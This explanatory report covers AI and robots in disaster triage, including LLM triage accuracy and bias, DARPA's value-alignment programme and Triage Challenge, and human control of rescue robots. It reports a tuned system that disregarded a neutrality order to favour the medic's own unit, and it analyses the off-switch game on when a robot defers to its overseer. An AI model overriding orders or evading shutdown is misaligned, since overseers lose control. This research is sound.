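The machine may not know which case it is facing. If p is the probability of the better case, treating B first gives 0.80 + 0.30p expected survivors, while treating A first gives 0.95 in either case. The two are equal at p = 0.5, so the machine should recommend treating B first when p is higher and A first when it is lower.

A closer look at B could settle the question. Suppose the look always gives the right answer, and the machine starts at 50%. Half the time the medic will treat B first, with 1.10 expected survivors, and half the time A first, with 0.95, for an average of 1.025. If the look takes no time, it therefore adds 0.075 expected survivors.

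But both patients get worse while the medic waits. If their chances fall in a straight line, each minute costs about 0.03 expected survivors at 50% confidence, so the look is worth taking only if it lasts less than two and a half minutes:

| Confidence in the better case | Gain from an instant, perfect look | Longest look worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | 38 seconds |
| 50% | 0.075 | 2 minutes 30 seconds |
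| 90% | 0.015 | 25 seconds |

A less reliable look justifies less delay. If it is right 80% of the time, the limit at 50% confidence drops to a minute and a half. At 90% confidence, the machine shouldn't spend even a second looking, because a bad result would still leave a 69% chance of the better case, and B would still go first.

These limits apply when the medic is waiting for the drone. If the drone looks at patients while the medic is walking over or busy with someone else, it doesn't delay anyone's care. It should use that time to look at people whose place in the order could still change, even though others may be easier to see.

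### Can a language model do the ranking?

Hagiwara and colleagues gave six language models written descriptions of patients from an imagined bombing at a football stadium. On 54 cases from training materials, GPT-4 chose the correct START tag 72% of the time and Claude Opus 4 chose it 66% of the time. On cases that another model had written to fit START, GPT-4 scored 85% and Claude Opus 4 scored 92%.

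Three doctors couldn't tell the two kinds of case apart. But the artificial cases used a smaller vocabulary, and automatic checks had made sure the description matched the vital signs, so the lower scores are probably a better guide to how the models would do on a medic's hurried notes. The prompt described the four categories without listing START's steps, so the models may also have lost marks for using a different rule.

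In *Aligning a Large Language Model Protocol-Based Medical Triage Decision Making*, Veenhuis, Bray and colleagues (2025) tested a language model with and without the steps of a triage protocol. Without them, the model rated 1,000 simulated battlefield casualties as less serious than they were. Adding a protocol helped, and adding worked examples helped more, especially with the START protocol. With SALT, though, the model tagged more yellow patients red.

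An even safer system would use the model to pick out the breathing rate, pulse and other signs from the notes, and ordinary code to apply the protocol. A medic could then check each reading, and the code would never skip a step.

Hospital tests are larger, although emergency departments can usually give each patient more care than responders can after a disaster. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models' urgency ratings with physicians' ratings for 39,375 patients in Greece, using a five-level scale. The best models matched the physicians 61.7% of the time.

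In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), the most accurate of five models, Gemini-3-Flash, matched human ratings only 44.3% of the time. All five came within one level more than 82% of the time, but a one-level error matters a great deal for someone who needs resuscitation. Humans put 16.8% of the patients in the most urgent level, which is for people in that condition. Gemini put only 1.6% there and rated most of the other patients in that group one level lower.

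In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, matched the reference level on 77.3% of written respiratory questions. It ranked 4.7% of all cases and 8% of high-risk cases too low. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better, but they would need testing on disaster cases.

Before an agency buys a triage tool, it should run a separate test of the tool's consistency, since a patient's tag shouldn't depend on how a medic phrases a request. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* has a good design for this. The researchers gave 391 cases to ChatGPT-4 with nine different prompts and ran each combination of case and prompt ten times. Repeating a prompt shows how much the answers vary at random, and changing the prompt shows the effect of wording.

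A patient's gender can also change how a model rates them. *EQUITRIAGE* changed only the gender in each case, and all five models changed their ratings more often than the 5% allowed for random variation. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 12% of cases, and ranked the woman lower about twice as often as the man. Gemini also ranked women lower more often, but by a smaller margin, while another model ranked men lower slightly more often.

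A model trained on human triage decisions can reproduce their bias. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) uses this to measure bias, by training a model to copy past triage decisions along with any bias in them. A simple precaution at a disaster is to withhold information that the triage protocol doesn't use, which for adults under START includes name, gender and nationality.

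### Values that no measurement can settle

Even with perfect survival estimates, people would disagree about who should go first. Saving the most lives means treating A first in the worse case. The best argument for this aim is that people would agree to it in advance. Someone who didn't know whether they would be A or B would have a 47.5% chance of surviving if A went first, and 40% if B did. But real people know something about their odds. Those who are old or already ill will often be the hard cases, so they can predict that this rule will tend to put them last.

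Treating the worst-off first would improve their chance of survival. If the medic treats A first, A has a 0.9 chance of surviving and B has only 0.05, so B is all but abandoned. Treating B first raises B's chance to 0.2 and lowers A's to 0.6, which is still good, but it leads to 15 more deaths for every 100 such pairs. The rule also has no built-in limit, so it could keep a medic busy with people nobody can save while others get worse.

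A coin toss gives both people an equal chance of going first, and nobody has to judge whose life matters more. In the worse case it would give 0.875 expected survivors, less than the 0.95 from treating A first. A coin toss makes more sense for near-ties, which will be common because survival estimates are rough. A program always breaks ties somehow, even if nobody chose the method. If it uses the order in which drones found people, it will favour those in the open. A random draw would be fairer, unless one patient is much closer to the medic.

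The argument for treating young people first is that they have lived less and have more to lose. Suppose that in the worse case B is 20 and would live another 60 years, while A is 70 and would live another 15. Treating A first saves more lives, but treating B first saves more years, an average of 21 compared with 16.5. The reply is that A would also lose all the life they have left. Age may already lower A's survival estimate, so counting years could penalise A twice for being old. Some people would also count the expected quality of those years, since that is part of what treatment achieves, but this would rank disabled people lower for a condition unrelated to their injuries.

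One reason to treat an injured medic first is that ten minutes of care might let them return to treating others. This is an argument for saving the most lives, so it doesn't cover a medic with a crushed pelvis, who won't work again that day. Others would say responders have earned priority by taking risks for strangers. By that reasoning, a neighbour who dug through the rubble by hand has earned it too, but has no uniform for a machine to recognise.

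The attacker may be the hardest person to rank. *Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Patient A has set off a bomb and is bleeding heavily from the abdomen, while Patient B, a victim, is bleeding moderately from the arm. Many people would treat B first, because A caused the shortage of care and B shouldn't have to suffer for it.

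*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) calls this principle moral desert. Its definition also favours patients who were not responsible for their injuries, so it could count against a speeding driver or someone who ignored an evacuation order. Medics have neither the time nor the evidence to judge guilt, and early reports after an attack are often wrong. A machine would have even less evidence, so it should rank a suspected attacker by injury, like anyone else. Rescuers might have to stay away if the attacker may still be armed, but only to protect themselves.

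### Fitting a machine to a medic's choices

In the Moment, a DARPA research programme, approaches these disagreements differently. Its aim when announced was to match algorithms to trusted human decision-makers in situations with no single right answer (DARPA, 2022). DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) reports that the agency had chosen the research teams. The hope is that medics will hand decisions to a machine that chooses as they would.

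Hu and colleagues built a dataset of 62 written scenarios covering six traits, including fairness, moral desert and a preference for saving the most people. Each scenario offers choices that show a high or low level of a trait. Without instructions about the trait, the language model Llama 2 13B chose the option matching the target level about half the time. The researchers then wrote prompts describing high and low levels of the trait, sampled several answers to each, and combined the answers in a weighted vote. With this method, the model matched the target 83% of the time for high levels and 86% for low ones.

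The scenario writers meant the correct answers to be obvious to people, so this shows that a model can follow a stated value in easy cases, but not that the value is good.

Adams and colleagues made the control more precise. Their model scores each choice from 0 to 100 on a trait, and a simple calculation picks the choice closest to the target. This improved the match by 31% on average. In the bombing example, the ordinary model treated the bomber, whose wound was more urgent, but the system treated the victim when the target was set to a high focus on moral judgement. *ALIGN* (2025) shows the same reversal with a badly injured thief and the person who tried to stop the theft.

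In a more worrying example from Adams and colleagues, an army medic with orders to treat American and other casualties neutrally must choose between a soldier from the medic's own unit and an enemy. The ordinary model followed the orders and treated the enemy. When the target for favouring one's own group was set at 90, the system chose the soldier. This matched the target as intended but disregarded an order. Such an order should be a hard limit, like an order to stay out of a chemical spill.

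The evidence is mixed on whether people trust a system more when it shares their preferences. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025), the first structured test, with 32 medics and other clinicians, found no significant effect. After the researchers made the scenarios clearer, participants in the next test trusted a system more if it shared their preference between saving the most people and treating the worst injured first. Matching on quality of life was linked to trust only after the researchers changed how they scored that trait, so this result needs a fresh test.

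In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues found a weak correlation between similarity and trust among 64 military medical staff. The correlation was about 0.22, so similarity explained roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to choose between a matched system and an ordinary one, they picked the matched one 85% of the time. These results are compatible because a forced choice reveals even a slight preference.

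People without medical training also trust a machine more when it agrees with them. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) tested 263 such civilians and found that agreement raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87%. Explanations helped most when the person already agreed with the system. These participants had no medical expertise, so their trust is a poor sign of good judgement.

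British researchers ran similar trials with military medics in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the scenarios tested whether medics would treat an attacker or a victim first, and whether they favoured people from a similar military background. Participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" whose decisions they had reviewed was an AI. Cohn and colleagues also concealed this. Hiding it prevents participants' attitudes to AI from affecting the results, but medics in the field would know they were dealing with an AI and might delegate less.

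These studies measured trust and willingness to delegate, not whether more patients would survive. The programme is nevertheless moving towards giving the machine more independence. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, which builds some of the software, reports that the second phase began in April 2025 and is about delegating high-stakes decisions to AI with no human in the loop.

### Who should set the values?

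Experts may never agree on one ranking. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that extensive research has not produced a global consensus on triage values, and that a single set of preferences may not suit everyone.

Letting each medic set the values respects that disagreement, but two people with the same wounds could get different treatment depending on whose settings the machine used. This already happens with human medics, but a hundred machines could apply one medic's preferences across a whole city, and patients would have no way of knowing.

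Before a disaster happens, a public authority should set the values the machine uses to rank injured people. It should do this within the law, after consulting medics and the people most likely to lose out. In a public consultation, a majority may vote for its own prejudices, so the authority should rule out some grounds for ranking from the start, including guilt, nationality and membership of the medic's own group. It could then make saving the most lives the default and settle near-ties by random draw.

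McVay and colleagues also measured whether medics prefer to search for more patients or stay with the ones they have, and how much priority they give their own safety. The right choices depend on the site and on how many teams are coming, so it makes sense to leave those settings to commanders on the day.

The machine can also show medics when the ranking depends on which aim they choose. When B has a 0.5 chance, saving the most lives and helping the worst-off both put B first. When B's chance is 0.2, the two aims give different orders, and the screen should show both, with the expected survivors for each. A medic who departs from the default could briefly record why, and the authority could review those reasons before the next disaster.

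## Do medics save more people with machines than without them?

At a staged disaster in Texas in November 2026, two medics working alone found about half of the casualties. A team that combined medics with drones and robot dogs found all of them, according to TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site. The comparison comes from the DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-year contest to find out how machines can help medics in the first minutes of a mass-casualty incident. The result is encouraging for casualties who are hidden from view, but it is stronger evidence that machines help medics find people than that they help medics save them.

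### The first two events

DARPA opened the contest in November 2023 and held one main event each autumn. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* describes separate competitions for robots and for software that makes predictions from patient records. A third competition, held in a simulated world, ended after the first year.

The robots had to find actors and manikins, judge their injuries from a distance and send reports. The first three courses simulated a battlefield, a convoy ambush and an aeroplane crash, according to *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025).

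Two teams became the main rivals. DART (Drone-Assisted Rapid Triage), from the research organisation Battelle, uses only drones. RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, combines drones with three Boston Dynamics Spot robot dogs. DART won in 2024 with 92.5 points, and RoboScout came third with 73.

In 2025 DARPA added more smoke, darkness and walking casualties. The judges gave five points for locating someone and four for a correct answer on severe bleeding, and took away two for a wrong one. DARPA's *Systems Competition* gives these scores for the top five of nine teams:

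| Team | Night ambush | Aeroplane crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 192 | 536 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 247 | 383 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 279 | 267 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 162 | 321 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 278 | 109 | 387 |

DART won because of its score on the crash course. It came only fourth at night, so a fire chief who expects to work in the dark would learn more from the separate scores than from the total. The University of Maryland reports in *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again* that RoboScout also received an award for finding the most casualties.

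Medics first took part that year, in a demonstration alongside the scored runs (DARPA 2025). They became part of the scoring in 2026.

### Four tests without medics

For the final, DARPA first tested each skill separately. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) sets out the four tests:

| Test | Task | What earned points |
|---|---|---|
| Find and locate | Search a course for 15 minutes | Early finds, less a penalty for false alarms |
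| Rapid triage | Sort people at known positions within 5 minutes | Early correct categories, less a penalty for wrong ones |
| Trauma assessment | Report injuries, alertness and evacuation priority | Correct answers, however late |
| Vital signs | Measure heart rate and breathing rate | Readings within 5 heartbeats or 3 breaths a minute of the true rate |

The rapid test's categories differed from those of START and SALT. Urgent patients had either severe bleeding that needed treatment within five minutes or a breathing problem that needed it within ten. The machine sorted everyone else into people who could walk, people who couldn't, and the dead. Splitting the urgent group this way lets a medic have a tourniquet ready before reaching a bleeding patient.

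The score for the first test was

S = 100 × Σ(L − 0.5K) ÷ (C × T)

The judges divided the run into five-second steps. For each step, they took the number of casualties found so far and subtracted half the number of false alarms so far. They added up the results and expressed the total as a percentage of the maximum possible. A negative total counted as zero, and a score of 100 would mean that the machines had found everyone immediately.

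Suppose there are 10 casualties. Fifteen minutes contain 180 steps, so the maximum is 10 × 180 = 1,800. If the machines find eight people at minute 5, those finds count for the remaining 120 steps and add 8 × 120 = 960, which is 53% of the maximum, for a score of 53. Two false alarms at the same moment subtract 0.5 × 2 × 120 = 120, which lowers the score to 47.

A team that found nobody until minute 7 and then found all ten people at once would also score 53. Unless someone died in the extra two minutes, most commanders would prefer that result, because the faster team missed two people.

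The formula also affects how sure a machine should be before it reports a casualty. A false alarm loses half the points that a real find at the same moment would gain, so a report raises the score on average if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. DARPA capped the number of reports, which discouraged wild guessing. A medic might want a higher or lower threshold, depending on how long a wasted trip would take.

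For alertness, evacuation priority and vital signs, a wrong answer scored the same as no answer, so a team could guess without hurting its score. That is a poor way to score a medical device, because a medic who sees a wrong number may not check the pulse, as they would if the reading were blank.

### The test with medics

The four best teams in these tests went on to work with medics. The machines searched by themselves for ten minutes, then medics entered with a map of the casualties on a phone or tablet. From that point, people with life-threatening injuries began to get worse, and each had a fixed time after which nobody could save them. The judges tracked the medics' positions and counted a casualty as treated if a medic arrived with enough time left to treat the injury.

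The score combined five measures:

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Share of severely injured people whom medics treated in time | 20% |
| Fast and accurate location by the machines | 25% |
| Fast and accurate first triage by the machines | 25% |
| Correct evacuation priorities near the end of the run | 15% |
| Correct choice of people for the first evacuation vehicles | 15% |

The vehicles had 4 to 12 seats, and the judges divided the number of correct choices by the number of seats. A team also received 15 bonus points if its machines ran without manual control at least 60% of the time.

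Only the first measure directly counted people who would have died without a medic. Treating all of them rather than none was worth 20 points, so the autonomy bonus was worth as much as treating three-quarters of them. Under these rules, a team could win without saving the most lives, although Infobae, an Argentine news site, writes that DARPA gave RoboScout the prize for saving the most.

Tucker describes a rehearsal in the summer of 2026 that staged a 13-vehicle pile-up with about two dozen casualties. Two medics waited for ten minutes while RoboScout's machines filled the map with pins, red for urgent, yellow for less urgent and black for dead. The pins came with photographs and findings such as an amputation or closed eyes. Before running in, the medics agreed which numbered patient each would treat first.

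During the rehearsal, a medic was about to put a tourniquet on a manikin's severed arm when blood burst from its thigh. The map had helped the medic decide where to go, but it could not replace the examination. The medic called the live pictures "game-changing", but belonged to the University of Maryland Medical Center's trauma unit and so was not entirely independent of the team. The rehearsal can't show how much time the machines saved, because nobody ran the same pile-up without them.

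### How a robot measures a pulse without touching anyone

RoboScout's drones search open ground with colour and thermal cameras and a laser rangefinder. Its robot dogs check places that drones can't see, such as basements and the space under vehicles, and also carry a 3D camera, radar, a microphone and a loudspeaker.

To measure a pulse, a robot dog extends its arm and points a high-resolution camera at the person's forehead and cheeks. Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin, too little for a person to notice. Software records the colour over time and finds the frequency at which it varies. A pattern that repeats 1.2 times a second, for example, means 72 beats a minute. Its 3D camera measures breathing from the rise and fall of the chest.

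Both measurements need a steady view. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, point out that a drone's movement can hide the movement of a casualty's chest. This is a good reason to pair drones with ground robots, which can stand still.

Actors can fake a wound but not an abnormal heart rate, so DARPA used athletes, some pedalling on exercise bikes and others with a resting pulse of about 40. Chest bands measured the true rate, according to DARPA's (2026) slides from May. Robots could ask the volunteers to keep still, and those who were able to would do so for up to 30 seconds.

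RoboScout won this test, but healthy athletes are a poor substitute for bleeding patients. Heavy blood loss reduces blood flow to the skin, so the colour signal is likely to be weakest in some of the patients who most need attention. Dust or blood on the face would also make the signal harder to read.

The robots assessed alertness by talking to people. If someone made no sound after two spoken prompts, the rules classed their speech as absent. But at a real site, the person might be deaf, speak another language or not hear the robot over a generator. The robots also checked for movement, which would catch some of these mistakes.

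### From readings to a priority

DARPA's evacuation order depended mainly on alertness. Living people who neither spoke nor moved came first, followed by people who responded abnormally, then people who were alert but couldn't walk. People who could walk and the dead came last. A program can apply this rule easily if it has all the readings, but in practice some will be missing and others will contradict each other.

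RoboScout uses what its leader, Derek Paley, calls an inference engine. Paley says it combines live observations with historical data to infer things the sensors can't measure directly, including evacuation priority (Herschbach, 2026). Infobae reports that the historical data include statistics from real trauma cases.

Another team, Chiron, has explained its method in more detail. Rusiecki and colleagues built a Bayesian network, a diagram of how injuries and signs affect one another, with a probability attached to each link. They had no suitable data on mass-casualty incidents, so they interviewed three emergency medicine experts and converted phrases such as "highly likely" into probabilities. They gave strong links, such as the one between losing a leg and severe bleeding, values of 0.8 to 0.95.

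Such a network can combine conflicting evidence. For example, suppose a camera image shows that someone has lost a leg, which gives a 90% chance of severe bleeding, but a second program that looks for blood reports none. Suppose also that this program misses 40% of severe bleeds and correctly reports no blood in 95% of people who aren't bleeding severely. The chance that the person is bleeding severely and the program misses it is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The chance that they aren't bleeding severely and the program correctly reports no blood is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. Given the report of no blood, the chance of severe bleeding is therefore 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.095), or 79%, so the person should still be treated as urgent.

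Chiron's version in 2024 was cruder. It accepted each program's answer as a fact and used the network to fill in the blanks. The team tested it on 20 casualties from two runs, with nine findings to report for each person:

| | Answers given, of 180 | Correct answers | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection programs alone | 55 | 25 | 46% |
| With the network | 171 | 96 | 56% |

Correct answers rose from 14% to 53% of all findings. Most of the gain came from answering more questions, and the scoring that year did not penalise wrong answers. Severe bleeding is probably the most important finding for a medic, and the network was right about it for 12 of the 19 people the robots found, compared with the nine or ten expected from a coin toss.

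The network also answered correctly about head injuries in 15 of 19 cases, even though the detection programs had supplied no answers about heads. It may have inferred these answers from other signs, or most of the casualties may have had normal heads. Rusiecki and colleagues compared their results with random answers. Comparing them with a program that always gave the most common answer would have been a harder test.

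### The final in November 2026

The final took place from November 5 to 13 at Disaster City, a training site near College Station, Texas. The four semi-finalists worked with medics on two 25-minute courses, which simulated a tornado strike on a market by day and an attack on a military base by night. The best two then competed at a mock infrastructure site with civilian and military casualties.

DARPA's *Triage Challenge* lists RoboScout as the winner of the $1.5 million grand prize and DART as the runner-up, with $500,000. DART had won three of the four separate tests, while RoboScout had won only the vital signs test. RoboScout had finished second in the semi-finals.

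The most detailed accounts of the runs come from the press. Infobae and UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA* both credit a report by Ars Technica, and TecnoAndroid's account closely matches theirs, so all three probably rely on that one report.

These accounts plausibly explain DART's defeat. Its drones were very fast but could assess each person only once, while RoboScout's machines could return. Five minutes before the end of the final, RoboScout's team paused treatment to review its priorities and noticed that three people who had seemed stable were getting worse from internal bleeding.

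The separate triage and trauma tests could not have shown this strength, because the casualties' conditions stayed the same throughout each run. Someone with a hidden bleed can look well at minute 10 and be close to death at minute 20, so if a machine never checks them again, its pin on the map will be out of date.

However, the timing of the review also suited the scoring. DARPA judged evacuation priorities by each person's condition in the last five minutes and let teams revise their answers until the end. A real incident has no scheduled end, and medics would need a very good reason to stop treating people for a review. It would be better for the machines to repeat their rounds while the medics keep working and alert them only when someone's condition changes.

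RoboScout's crew used manual control for nearly 40% of each run, or almost ten minutes of a 25-minute one. That is just low enough to earn the autonomy bonus, so the crew may have chosen to drive as much as the rules allowed. The figure may also overstate how much people drove, because the rules counted all the time a crew member spent near the controls, even if that person was steering one machine while the others moved by themselves. Still, this was supervised autonomy with a lot of help, so it doesn't show that the machines could have done the job alone.

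The number of casualties on the tornado course is uncertain. TecnoAndroid gives 54 in one place and 34 in another, Infobae gives 54, and DARPA's rules don't specify a number. The extra 20 could be people the judges did not score, but that is a guess. Whichever count is right, medics with machines found everyone, and medics alone found about half.

### Were two medics a fair comparison?

The machines very likely helped the medics find people, because the gap between finding half of the casualties and finding all of them is probably too large to be luck. The size of the benefit is much less certain, since each finalist had only one championship run, and neither TecnoAndroid nor Infobae reports how many times the medics worked alone. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, therefore went too far when he said after the final that the agency had "decisively proven" the advantage of teams of humans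 and machines.

The groups being compared also differed in size. The rules allowed each team up to six crew members besides the medics. The crew had to stay off the course, but a real rescue service could send six extra people in to search. To justify buying the machines, a test should compare them with those six people, or with one ordinary drone whose pilot tells the medics by radio where to go.

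DARPA's final rules also gave the machines a ten-minute head start on the medics, up from five minutes in its slides from May. This is fair if a drone can reach the site before the ambulance does. Tucker describes that plan, with medics studying the map on the way. But in Maryland Today's *Robots to the Rescue*, medical staff set up the system themselves when they arrive. If they have to wait ten minutes for a map, someone who needs a tourniquet within five will die. When medics set up the system themselves, at least one of them should start treating people at once.

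Even a perfect map lets medics treat more people only if they have time for the extra patients it shows. Suppose two medics can treat ten urgent patients before time runs out, and without the map they find only half of those who need treatment. If there are ten patients, they treat five, and a complete map could double that. If there are 24, they already find 12, which is more than they can treat. The map would then save more people only by helping the medics choose better whom to treat, which depends on the accuracy of the triage.

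The press accounts compare how many people the two groups found, not how many they treated in time. DARPA must have the number treated in time for the teams with machines, because it was part of the score. Publishing that number for every run, along with the same number for medics working without machines, would do a lot to answer the question.

### Actors, fake blood and a night to retrain

DARPA worked hard to make the runs realistic. About 500 volunteers wore imitation wounds, and the organisers warmed the fake blood so that it would cool on the ground as real blood does. Teams had no internet or cloud computing during runs, which is a reasonable assumption for a disaster. But the rules excluded extreme heat, uncontrolled fire and hazardous materials, and the organisers could delay a run for high wind or heavy rain.

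The imitation wounds are a bigger problem because the machines had also learned mostly from imitations. RoboScout trained its software on more than 4,000 colour images and 1,000 thermal and 3D images, plus artificial ones. A RoboScout engineer quoted in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* said robots will miss things that were not in their training data, such as a person half buried in rubble. According to UA.News, Jeremy Pamplin, who managed the contest for DARPA, said the teams' models still need testing on data from real trauma patients because they had learned mainly in simulated conditions.

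The contest also gave teams a chance to recover from failure, which a disaster would not. Paley admitted that nothing worked on the first day, and the team retrained its models overnight. The next day's runs took place at the same site, with the same kind of make-up. Each volunteer also carried a small white box with an earpiece, which announced changes in their condition, and a program retrained on pictures from the site could in principle learn to detect the box. The first day's results would be more relevant to a rescue service, because it will have no earlier pictures of the disaster it is sent to.

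The correct answers came from DARPA's definitions and the script for each casualty. Severe bleeding, for example, included visible blood on at least four parts of the body. That is a reasonable rule for a contest, but an uninjured person could meet it after carrying someone who was bleeding. A machine could therefore score 100 and still make some wrong decisions about real patients.

### A contest without human checks

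Crew members were not allowed to confirm or reject the categories that the machines proposed, mark a casualty on an image, or take a photograph for the software to analyse. This was because DARPA wanted to measure the algorithms, and help from a skilled person would have made a weak algorithm look good.

The rule still allowed medics to send corrections from the course, and teams could let their systems use them. A medic who found a pulse in someone with a black pin could update the map this way. But nobody could check the pins before the medics acted on them.

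A rescue service would probably want a person to check the machine's pins against the photographs, but the contest can't show what difference this would make. The person might notice that a red pin marks a shop mannequin, or might approve every pin without looking closely because the machine has been right so far. Checking also takes time, which matters when someone needs help within five minutes. A useful follow-up would run the same course with no check, with every pin checked, and with checks only for people marked dead or of uncertain status.

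### Evidence from real patients

The other half of the contest used records of real people. According to DARPA's *Predicting the Future of Trauma Care*, teams trained their software on more than 6,000 trauma centre cases to predict which patients would need a life-saving treatment. In the final they faced three tasks:

- Use the first five minutes of care before hospital to predict treatments needed hours later.
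- Keep updating a forecast of what each patient would need in the next 20 minutes.
- Adjust the recommendations to the medical resources available.

The second task is close to RoboScout's search for hidden bleeding. The last resembles the question in SALT of whether someone can survive with the care available.

In 2025, DARPA scored the software with different amounts of information. MSAI, the winning team, scored 25.87 with detailed health records, 25.99 with basic ones and 25.53 with vital signs alone. Coordinated Robotics, which came second, dropped a little more, from 26.40 to 24.40. If the three sets of cases were equally difficult, most of the useful information was in the vital signs. Remote measurement would then be well worth improving, though medical equipment is likely to give less noisy readings than a camera filming a dusty face.

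These predictions come from records, so they don't show whether a medic would have acted on them or whether more patients would have lived. All of RoboScout's and DART's results come from staged events. Pamplin told reporters that mass-casualty incidents are hard to study, partly because each one is different, nobody knows when one will happen, and the injured can't consent to research in advance.

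Car crashes and fires happen every week, though, so they would be a good place to start. RoboScout's team is adapting its software for helmets, body cameras and smartphones, so ambulance crews could collect readings without a robot. At first the crews should not see the software's assessments, so a mistake couldn't affect anyone's care. Researchers could compare those assessments with what the hospital later found, counting missed bleeds separately from false alarms. If the software did well, an ambulance service could show crews the software's map in some weeks and not in others, and compare how long the most badly injured waited for treatment and how many survived.

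## Whose orders should the machine follow, and when may it act or refuse on its own?

A machine at a disaster site should usually leave a risky decision to the incident commander, or to someone the commander has put in charge, even when it estimates that acting would be better. But this deference takes time, and the person may be exhausted, busy or wrong. Designers must therefore decide which decisions the machine should ask about, who may answer, and what the machine does with an order that looks dangerous.

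### What the commander knows

Suppose a beam blocks a void and a robot calculates that it can pull the beam clear. The commander may know that a squad is working on the other side of the pile, or that engineers have just measured movement in the building next door, but the robot's sensors cover only its immediate surroundings. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that even a robot that knows exactly what people want can choose a disastrous plan if it lacks one key fact.

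The commander can also coordinate. When a rescuer at Surfside heard sounds like a column shifting, everyone left the pile. A machine that keeps to its own plan then is one more thing for people to track. IJtsma and Hargis (2026), in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, cite evidence that more autonomy often creates new supervision work, since people have to monitor the machine, redirect it, diagnose its failures and pass on what it finds. They want designers to account for this work before building anything. A robot that clears its own path saves its driver some effort, but everyone nearby needs to know where it has moved the rubble.

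Finally, the commander is responsible for the site. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) note in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* that a robot has no legal standing. If it makes a fatal choice by itself, it may be unclear who, if anyone, should have prevented it.

### What the commander costs

The best field evidence on what a person adds to a robot team comes from Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. Their robots had adjustable autonomy, meaning people could change how much the robots decided for themselves during the job. The main experiment had twelve 30-minute searches at a test site in Brisbane. In each, three or four ground robots looked for 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a dummy representing a survivor.

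In half the runs, an operator could drive the robots, give them tasks or mark areas to search first. The operators drove for only about two minutes per run and mostly set priorities. In the other runs, the robots chose where to go, and the operator only confirmed what they had found.

The robots found 90 of 96 objects with an operator directing them and 81 without. Seven of the nine extra objects came from one pair of runs, in which a new obstacle had left only a narrow gap on the course. The robots got stuck there by themselves and found 7 objects. With an operator, they got through and found 14. In the other five pairs, they found 76 objects with an operator and 74 without, though the 74 apparently includes two finds confirmed just after time ran out. The operators therefore helped a lot in the one pair of runs where something unusual happened and made little difference in the rest.

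Directing the robots also slowed the operators. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new find, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they didn't have to direct the robots. They took another 1 minute 41 seconds to report it, compared with 31 seconds. In one run, a robot detected the dummy after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the picture for another ten minutes and reported it only after almost 14. When the same operator left the robots alone, they took three and a half minutes longer to detect the dummy, but the operator reported it six minutes sooner.

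The comparison is a little unfair to the operators. Nobody had told them to minimise this delay, and they always did the directed run first, so by the second run they had already seen the objects on that course. In a real disaster, though, the delay would still have kept a casualty waiting.

People can also make things worse by stepping in. On an earlier run in a cave, operators lost confidence in the robots' own driving, took control, and rolled the robots over. Both operators in the experiment were experts with about 100 hours of practice, and both found the directed runs more mentally demanding. A tired rescuer who first used the robot that morning would probably do worse. At the World Trade Center, exhausted people watching the robots' video missed remains.

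### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the choice between acting and asking as a simple game. A robot is designed to do what is best for a person but has incomplete information about how good a planned action would be. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Let U be the value of the action to the person, with zero for switching off. Acting at once is worth the average of U over everything the robot considers possible, written E[U]. If the robot waits, it gets U only in the cases where the person allows the action. If π(U) is the chance that the person allows an action of value U, the gain from waiting is

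Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A perfectly rational person allows good actions and stops bad ones. Waiting for that person's decision keeps all the gains and avoids all the losses, so Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. An uncertain robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, because it can learn about U from the person's decision.

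If the robot is certain about U, it has nothing to learn from the person's answer, and if the person sometimes errs, waiting for that answer can only hurt. Waiting is also never better than the robot's own best choice if the person's answer has no connection to U. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

### Should the robot move the debris?

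Suppose that moving a piece of debris has a 70% chance of opening a route to a survivor, worth +10, and a 30% chance of causing a slide, worth −20. Leaving it alone is worth 0.

- Acting alone is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- A perfect commander allows only the good moves, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.
- A commander who is wrong 20% of the time allows 80% of the good moves and 20% of the bad ones. Asking is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4.

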